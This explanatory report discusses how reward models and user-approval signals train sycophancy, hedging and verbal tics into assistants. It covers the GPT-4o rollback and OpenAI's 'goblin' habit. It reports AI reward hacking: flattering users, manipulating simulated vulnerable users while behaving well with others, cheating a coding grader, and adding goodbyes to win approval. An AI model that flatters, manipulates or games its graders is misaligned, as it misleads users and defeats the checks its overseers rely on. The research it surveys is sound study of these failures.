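Some researchers edit the reward model directly instead of retraining it. Most reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of many internal numbers. If some combination of those numbers rises and falls with a feature such as hedging, a developer can remove that combination's influence on the score.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five reward models. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. After the edit, the models still preferred direct answers when they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but preferred hedged answers when they couldn't. Their general accuracy hardly changed. The test used only doubts about the answer itself, so it didn't measure whether reward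 models favor boilerplate such as "consult a professional".

The same edit failed on sycophantic agreement. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. The edit could not reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm. In these models, the signal for agreeing with the user seems to overlap with signals they need.

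*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had better results with a similar method. It prepares a separate edit for each of several named attributes, including hedging and sycophancy, and chooses which edits to apply to a new dataset. On three benchmarks where style and quality conflict, combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Retraining the same reward models on rewritten pairs, which is close to what Bharadwaj and colleagues did, raised it by only 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points.

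They also trained two small assistants on the edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results.

| Assistant | Sycophancy before training | After training on the original reward model | After training on the edited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that changing the reward model changes the assistant. Training on the original reward model increased sycophancy, and training on the edited one reduced it below the starting level without making the answers worse. But the sycophancy scores were low from the start, and the edits covered several attributes at once, so the sycophancy edit may not account for all of the reduction.

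Liu and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict those of Fein and colleagues, who checked whether the assistant still agreed with users who were right. Liu and colleagues measured overall quality and sycophancy, which could both look good even if the assistant had become less likely to agree with those users.

The reward has to depend on the evidence so that it doesn't penalize warranted agreement. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does this when training the assistant itself. It presents the same question with contexts that support opposite answers, and uses separate reward terms for resisting the user's pressure and for following the evidence. Since the right answer changes with the context, a model can't score well by never changing its answer. Another term rewards taking the position that the evidence supports, so a model can't score well with vague, neutral replies either.

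### What rebalancing leaves in place

Most of these methods correct only the features that someone has named, so balancing the data for openers does not correct sign-offs. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected five features, and Liu and colleagues chose from a prepared list.

Features that usually appear together cause a subtler problem. Suppose that in the original 1,000 pairs, every response with "Great question!" also ends with "You've got this!" The developer adds 200 reversed pairs that differ only in the opener. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by giving the opener a score of −1 and the encouraging last line a score of +1.405. The two still add up to 0.405, so the model's predictions for the original pairs don't change. But an assistant trained on these scores would drop the opener and keep the last line, which now scores higher alone than the two do together. Fein and colleagues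 suspect that something similar happens with complex biases, where correcting one feature redirects the bias to others.

Restricting the weights doesn't avoid this. *From Constitutions to Control* suggests ruling out positive weights for undesirable behaviors, which would reduce the reward model's weight on sycophancy to zero or below. But if the judge still prefers flattering responses, the reward model can predict the judge's choices better by putting more weight on a permitted behavior that tends to accompany flattery, such as warmth.

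Asking for explicit reasons doesn't necessarily help either. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare preferred and rejected responses and write criteria that explain the difference. It keeps only the criteria that reproduce the original labels. If raters had chosen responses for their flattery, this filter would favor criteria that reward flattery and discard ones that penalize it.

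The hardest case is a preference that raters really hold. If raters like "Great question!" and choose it 600 times in 1,000, then reversing 200 pairs replaces their judgment with the developer's rather than correcting an error in the data. That may be the right decision, but the developer has to repeat it whenever new preference data arrives, because the next 1,000 pairs will again split 600 to 400.

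The usual test of a reward model, how often it agrees with raters on pairs it hasn't seen, also works against the correction. On 1,000 new pairs that differ only in the opener, a reward model that favors responses with the opener agrees with the raters 600 times, while one that ignores the opener is at chance and agrees about 500 times. A developer choosing by this score would pick the model that rewards the opener. Liu and colleagues build the same constraint into their method by limiting each edit so that agreement with the raters' labels falls by no more than a fixed amount.

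## User approval as a training signal and a product demand

ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, and it had to withdraw the new version within days of releasing it. A few months later, users complained that the next model was too cold, and OpenAI responded by restoring some stock openers.

### The GPT-4o update

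OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

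In the first of two public explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, on May 2, it wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was the click reward, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

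A new reward can do this even if it is fairly small. Suppose that the main reward deducts 0.3 for flattery, that users' clicks add 0.3, and that the developer trains on a weighted average of the two. With flattery in 10% of the starting model's replies and β at 0.1, the formula from the first section gives these results:

| Weight on users' clicks | Combined reward for flattery | Share of replies with flattery after training |
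|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| 30% | −0.12 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 70% | +0.12 | 27% |

At a weight of 30%, the combined reward still penalizes flattery, but flattery is about six times as common as it would be without the clicks. A developer who checked only whether the total reward favored flattery would miss the change.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. Neither post gives results from retraining the model without the click reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

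### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

Before a release, OpenAI tests a model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and has experienced staff talk to it. It also runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at how they respond.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.

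The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this problem because they relied partly on the same measure as the training. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better.

Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In hindsight the tone was probably a clue, since people chatting with a more sycophantic model are likely to notice its manner before they notice that it agrees too often. OpenAI relied on favorable numbers over these impressions, and later said this was the wrong call.

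### Which fixes changed the incentive

| OpenAI's measure | What it acts on | Level |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, April 27 | The instructions the model reads | Symptom |
| Return to the earlier version | The weights in use | Removes the effect of the new reward from the product, but doesn't settle what the next model is trained on |
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | The training reward | Incentive, provided that flattery doesn't also raise long-term satisfaction |
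| Sycophancy tests, with the power to block a launch | Which models reach users | Neither, since the training reward stays the same |
| A choice of default personalities | The style each user gets | Symptom |

OpenAI also promised to refine its "core training techniques" to reduce sycophancy, which could mean anything from new example answers to a new reward. It later trained GPT-5 with a reward based on a sycophancy score.

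The launch rule is more useful than its place in the table suggests. OpenAI committed to treating personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them exactly and the A/B tests look good. The rule doesn't change what the model is rewarded for, but it gives the people who choose the rewards a reason to care about flattery. Under this rule, reports from a few testers that the model felt off could have delayed the April update.

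Of the measures in the table, only the promise to favor long-term satisfaction acts directly on the reward. It would help only if people who enjoy being flattered today are less satisfied with the assistant a month later.

### What a click measures

A paid rater usually compares two replies to the same prompt and follows written guidelines, while a user sees one reply and decides within seconds whether to rate it. If someone asks how to word a difficult email to their manager, any thumbs-up comes before the manager has read the email.

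When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge replies to somebody else's question, they picked the sycophantic version only about half the time. Users judging replies to their own questions are the ones being flattered, and they are probably less indifferent to praise of their own ideas.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

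Suppose, for example, that 10% of messages belong to personal conversations and get hearts 0.6% of the time, while the other 90% get them 0.044% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, but 60% of the hearts come from personal conversations. Most of what a reward model learned about popular replies would come from those conversations.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training. For all three, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

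| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. Comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of approval rewards than the GPT-4o episode, because nothing else changed between versions. The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version.

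If the baseline rate was around 0.1%, a 28% increase in hearts is only about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Everyone who used the aggressive version got the bubblier tone, including the great majority who never clicked anything.

When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model also began ending replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. The likely reason is that people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so goodbyes and hearts often appeared together in the data. The reward model learned to predict hearts from goodbyes, and the assistant learned to say goodbye, which could happen even if users didn't like the phrase.

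Their reward model also gave some correct refusals low scores, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Meta's data gives little reason to think that long-term measures will correct the problem. New users who left hearts on a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. A 10-point increase in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. This is only a correlation, and people who like a product may both click more and come back more. But if OpenAI had measured long-term satisfaction by whether people kept using ChatGPT, it might well have rewarded the same replies.

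An approval reward can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate the vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users are a simplification, but the result suggests that testing could miss this behavior. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

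### Do people prefer flattering assistants?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments on this question with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their analysis plans in advance. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Half of them got a model that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't.

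People who talked to the endorsing model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's conflict.

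Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the study, which is that they compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because in practice people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore show that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but not that they prefer flattery to a fair summary of both sides.

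*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments. In one, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three models, labeled only A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and one was neutral. GPT-4o wrote the neutral replies, and a second call to the model removed any validating language.

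When asked which model they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

If the remaining choices were evenly split, the sycophantic model beat each alternative by odds of about 2.4 to 1, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.88 under the earlier formulas. The human preference data in the previous section implied a bonus of 0.35 for agreement. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that letting people rate conversations about their own lives could reward flattery considerably more than ordinary preference data does.

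Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had up to 12 conversations with it about personal decisions. People who used the sycophantic model didn't seem to tire of its flattery. They kept rating its conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

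This result weakens the case for rewarding long-term satisfaction, at least over a period of weeks. A user in this study could be satisfied with the assistant in every session while becoming slightly less satisfied with the people around them, and ratings of the assistant would not show that decline. A reward that accounted for it would have to measure something outside the conversation. The effect was small, though, and the study used topics chosen so that uncritical support might do harm. I would expect a smaller effect with questions about spreadsheets.

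### Evidence that points the other way

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three system prompts and without one. The first prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the second made it mildly sycophantic, and the third told it to agree even when that meant contradicting the facts. Each of 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as whether to make a four-day week standard, with one of the four versions.

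On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 0.64 points lower than the default on satisfaction and 0.78 points lower on respect. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. Under repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the accurate version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

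The default model was already fairly sycophantic, so one reading is that users want a certain amount of agreement and gain nothing from more. If so, a developer could remove the worst sycophancy without losing approval, and would start to lose it only when the model became more candid than the current default. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one.

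In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The four versions produced no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts. The emails were simple, so candid criticism may have had little to improve.

Another experiment came much closer to testing stock openers. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The model either adapted to the person's opinion or gave both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Sun and Wang instructed the complimentary version to use phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and "You're absolutely right!"

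People found the model more authentic and trusted it more when it adopted their opinions in a neutral tone. When it also praised them, they found it less authentic and trusted it less. The combination seems to have made them suspect that the model was trying to please them.

Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing. In one experiment, they varied the tone of the replies independently of whether the replies endorsed the user. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how people rated quality or whether they would return. But endorsement raised people's trust in the model's integrity less when the tone was warm, a result that was only just statistically significant.

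So people may like sycophancy more for the agreement than for the compliments, which could make counting stock phrases a misleading measure of progress. Training a model only on user trust might eliminate "You're absolutely right!" but leave a model that agreed just as often and more convincingly.

### "Good question" comes back

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's measurements. But many users complained that GPT-5 was too formal and cold, and within the month OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier."

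In the announcement, OpenAI said users would notice "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company planned to roll out the change globally within a day. OpenAI also said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

That was an unusually direct reversal. In the same month, Anthropic was using its system prompt to instruct Claude Opus 4.1 never to open by calling a question good.

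Some people disliked the change immediately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user about to launch a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it hadn't before. The user had hoped the change would affect only the ChatGPT app.

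Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. OpenAI's claim that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy is also hard to assess, because its announcement gave no numbers and didn't say what the tests counted. If they counted endorsements of false claims and bad decisions, they could show no rise however often the model said "Good question." If they counted unearned praise, the result would be surprising unless the model praised only good questions, because OpenAI had just told it to praise people more.

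Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone didn't change what people concluded about their own conflicts, which suggests that a developer can add some warmth without distorting anyone's judgment. It is less clear that developers can train for warmth without side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper that three of them worked on, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

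### Letting users choose

OpenAI also responded to the complaints by giving users a choice of personalities. After the GPT-4o rollback, the company wrote that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it promised several default personalities. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users would soon be able to adjust the style. OpenAI later offered preset personalities, including one called Nerdy.

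Tastes clearly differ, which makes the case for such settings strong. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic model, so any single style would have disappointed close to half of them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concern, while about 10% were positive, and some of those users described the validation as therapeutic.

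Defaults still matter, because many people never open a settings menu. In ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the default tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 and cut teasers from GPT-5.3 Instant in March. By October, Anthropic had lengthened the list of stock phrases it bans in the Claude app.

People who defend warmth argue that it is a legitimate preference and part of what makes an assistant usable. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warned that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the perceived empathy and usability that lead people to adopt these systems. An assistant also can't correct people's mistakes if they stop using it because it seems cold. Naveed and Fain's results fit this worry, since people found the accurate version less respectful even though it was instructed to be respectful.

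The opposing argument is that approval is a poor guide to what serves people. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people in their experiment tried the alternatives and still preferred the sycophantic model. They therefore doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough, and think developers will have to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people know what they are choosing. Someone who turns on an encouraging style before a marathon knows why the assistant is encouraging them. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. The more objective they thought the model was, the more its flattery affected their judgment. A preference based on that mistake is weak evidence that the person wants flattery.

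This is a reason to let users set the tone of an answer but not its conclusions. Suppose someone shares a business plan that depends on customers paying twice what competitors charge. A warm assistant could begin by saying that the section on suppliers is thorough, while a blunt one could start with the price. Both would explain why the price is a problem, and neither would have to overpraise the plan.

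Tone and verdict are harder to separate in training, because a thumbs-up doesn't show which one the user liked. A developer could ask about them separately, but people who had just been told their plan was brilliant would probably rate the verdict highly too. Alternatively, the developer could use thumbs-up ratings only to compare replies that reach the same conclusion. Approval could then affect how the model delivers bad news without rewarding it for leaving the bad news out. This method would still reward "Great question!" if users liked it, and it would depend on a grader that can tell when two replies reach the same conclusion.

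## A verbal habit traced to its reward: OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. They might call a software bug a "gremlin", for example. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) is an unusually complete public account of one stock expression, tracing the habit to one of OpenAI's training rewards and describing the four remedies the company tried.

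The habit was using creature metaphors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", which covers both needless mentions of goblins and stock praise such as "Great question!" The case is therefore relevant to how a reward creates a stock phrase and how the phrase spreads.

The goblin case is a poorer guide to how easily a developer can remove praise. A program can count goblins, and a reader can usually tell whether the user had asked about them, but praise has no fixed vocabulary. OpenAI also found one main source for the goblins, the reward for an optional personality, which it could drop without losing much. Part of the reward for praise comes from raters and users who like it.

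### From complaints to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so we can't tell how often a typical user saw either word. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

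The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. According to Mint's *Explained*, Nerdy was one of four personalities that OpenAI added after many users found GPT-5 flat. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

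That concentration doesn't prove that a reward was at fault. Nerdy's system prompt called for "playful use of language", and people who choose such a personality may talk more about fantasy games. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same rules out the users' choice of topic as the cause. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

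The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of responses, and it doesn't measure the size of the bonus. The comparison also doesn't isolate the word, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been for the playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by rewriting one answer to add or remove a single feature. The difference hardly matters for the spread of goblins, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely. It matters more for the repair, because a reward for playfulness could make some other image common once the goblins were gone.

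### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

A model chooses words according to scores, and the same weights produce the scores for Nerdy responses and all others. Training on Nerdy responses may therefore also raise the score of "goblin" elsewhere. Suppose the word appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of others. If its score rises by 1 in both settings, it becomes about 2.7 times as common in each, reaching 2.7% of Nerdy responses and 0.027% of others, so most users would still rarely see it.

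OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. It didn't report the most direct test, which would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins.

The goblins led Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run a controlled experiment, reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example, then tested the models under other prompts. The table shows the results for models trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

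| Model | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |

The habit spread much less when the training prompt was more distinctive. With a prompt describing a playful mentor, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, compared with 16.6 and 9.6 in the table. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona would change the default, while training under an unusual prompt would mostly change one specific to that prompt.

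To test this, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt, before any fine-tuning. Across four habits and 15 prompts, the more the two differed, the less the habit spread. The correlation was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

This seems at first to make OpenAI's result harder to explain, because Nerdy is a distinctive prompt and the goblins should have been confined to it. The habit may already have entered the default persona. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the same training under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI's ordinary training data already contained some goblins, rewarding them later under Nerdy might have spread the habit in the same way. This is a conjecture, and the experiment trained small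 models to imitate examples, whereas OpenAI rewarded goblins through reinforcement learning.

Praise can apparently spread this way too. One of the four habits was praising users before solving a problem. The researchers taught it using only users who were right, then measured how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. Goblin training with no system prompt made the habit spread more widely when it was later taught under another prompt, cutting the gap from 20.7 points to 7.4.

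Other researchers have seen models carry rewarded habits into situations where they don't help. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), small models that had learned to favor option A on mathematics questions also chose it on 72–80% of questions about subjects such as biology and management. Comparison models chose it on 24–32%. The test had only 50 questions, so it is better evidence that the habit spread than of how much it spread. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code with many helper functions because such code had scored well. It kept doing so even when the required function name no longer matched anything in the code. The problem was hard to see in the total reward but showed up in a separate count of naming errors. OpenAI's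 goblins were similarly hard to spot, because no test score fell and no training metric jumped.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under. They penalized any change in the model's responses under no system prompt, but not changes under the training prompt. With this penalty, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% for the Qwen model and from 50.5% to 6.1% for the Llama model, while the rates under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could in principle use this method to give one personality its own vocabulary.

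They tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, on a coding task whose grader the model could cheat. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt. An ordinary penalty on drift, the β term from the first section, also stopped the cheating but lost most of the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 40.7% with the ordinary penalty and to 44.2% with the new one.

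### The loop through model-written data

Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for further training. OpenAI describes how this can turn a rewarded style into a lasting habit:

1. A reward favors playful writing.
2. Some of the playful responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's responses.
4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
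5. The model that learns from these examples uses the word more readily, including in responses that OpenAI may reuse again.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics.

A simple calculation shows why the loop is hard to stop by intervening at only one point. Suppose a word starts in 0.1% of responses, reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by 2.7 in each generation of models, and each generation learns its starting habits from the previous one's responses. After the first generation, the developer uses filtering to return the starting share to 0.1%.

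| Developer's action | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| Removes the reward only | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Filters the data only | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Does both | 0.27% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the developer only removes the reward or only filters the training data, use of the word stops growing but stays at its new level. Without filtering, the next model still learns the word from old responses, and while the reward remains, reinforcement learning brings the word back each time.

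### Four remedies for one habit

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy, March 2026 | The prompt that produced most of the goblins | The habit in the weights |
| Removing the reward that favored goblins | The incentive in later training | The habit in existing models and data |
| Filtering creature words from training data | The examples that later models learn from | The habit in existing models |
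| Banning creatures in Codex's instructions | What GPT-5.5 writes in Codex | The habit in the weights and in other products |

Retiring the Nerdy personality worked quickly because it didn't require retraining, and OpenAI credits it with a drop in creature words from GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions as rarely as everyone else, the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. The remaining third appeared in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy. The fix also has no close equivalent for praise, which the default personality produces too.

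Removing the reward and filtering the data each address one half of the loop. Filtering requires some judgment, because people do ask about goblins, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for praise would need a classifier or a grading model, which would have the same weaknesses as when used as a detector during reinforcement learning.

Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, so the company added a ban to Codex's instructions.

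Willison (2026) quotes the ban, which names goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, then adds "other animals or creatures", which also covers substitutes such as badgers. Codex may mention them only when they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the ban follows a rule against another stock pattern, in which the model promises to do something good instead of something obviously bad.

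### Removing the ban

OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". It copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The command doesn't change the model, so any goblins that return must come from habits already in the weights.

People outside OpenAI have also reported the creature words. Arena, a site where people compare language models, ran GPT-5.5 without a ban on these words and still saw them, according to a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Users of OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents, also reported the habit. One of them, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026), found it hilarious that the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

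The habit didn't appear everywhere. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked several models for their favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", ten times each. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the Codex instructions and never with them. GPT-5.5 never gave that answer in either condition. The paper took the results as evidence against a training artifact, but OpenAI's investigation suggests it was one. The test probably missed the habit because OpenAI had rewarded metaphors in playful prose, which a request for a single word doesn't call for.

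Another of these tests suggests that naming the banned word may make a model more likely to say it. When the author asked for a creature beginning with "G" and told the model to ignore its system prompt, GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" in none of ten trials without the Codex instructions and in three of ten with them. But GPT-5.2's count fell from five to one, so the effect, if it exists, isn't consistent.

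OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any goblin counts for models after GPT-5.5. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a system prompt that bans wording such as "delve", "genuinely" and "it's worth noting". The prompt doesn't mention creatures, which may mean that goblins have become rare enough that developers no longer need to ban them, but a missing entry in a sample prompt is weak evidence. Counting creature words in GPT-6 Astra's responses, with no ban in the prompt, would be a much better test of whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked.

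## Removing empty hedges without removing real uncertainty

Developers can remove openers like "Great question!" with almost no information lost, but some hedges tell users when an answer may be wrong. "I'm not certain about this date" is filler if the model adds it to every answer about history, but useful if the model adds it mainly when it has the date wrong. A list of phrases can't separate the two cases because the wording is the same.

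### When a hedge carries information

A model is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Most hedges have no number attached, but a hedge is still informative if answers that contain it are wrong more often than answers that don't.

Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 questions, hedge 280 of the answers and get 120 wrong.

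| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of hedged answers | 30% | 12% |
| Error rate of unhedged answers | 5% | 12% |
| Share of all errors that carry a hedge | 70% | 28% |

Model A hedges 28% of its answers, and those answers contain 70% of its mistakes. Model B also hedges 28% of its answers, but they contain only 28% of its mistakes, so checking them is no better than checking answers at random. Deleting model B's hedges would shorten its replies without losing useful information, but users need model A's hedges to decide which answers to check.

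Comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers only works between questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 20% of medical questions and 5% of trivia questions wrong, and adds a caveat to 90% of its medical answers and 10% of its trivia answers, whether or not it knows the answer. Over equal numbers of both, the hedged answers are wrong 18.5% of the time and the unhedged ones 6.5%, so the caveat looks informative. But within each topic, hedged and unhedged answers are wrong equally often. The caveat only reflects the topic, which the user already knows.

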